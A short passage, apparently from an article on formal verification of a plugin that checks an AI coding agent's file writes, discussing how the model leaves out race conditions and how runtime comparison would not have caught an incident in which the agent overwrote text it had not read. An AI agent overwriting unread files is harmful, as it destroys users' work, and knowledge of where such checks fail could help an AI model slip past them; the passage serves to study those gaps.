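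Ji also checked every admissible state of these small models and found that every unblocked action had a next state, so a bad result can't be missing just because an action has no result. But the models include only a few possible file contents, a fixed list of modules and one action at a time. If another program could change a file between the plugin's check and the agent's write, the real system could behave in a way the model leaves out. Ji acknowledges that formal checks can't establish that the chosen laws match the software.

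He suggests comparing each step of the running software with the model, and having developers review the model whenever the software does something the model doesn't allow. This would detect many omissions, at least after the fact. But it would not have raised an alarm when the agent overwrote the unread text, because the model had predicted that step correctly.
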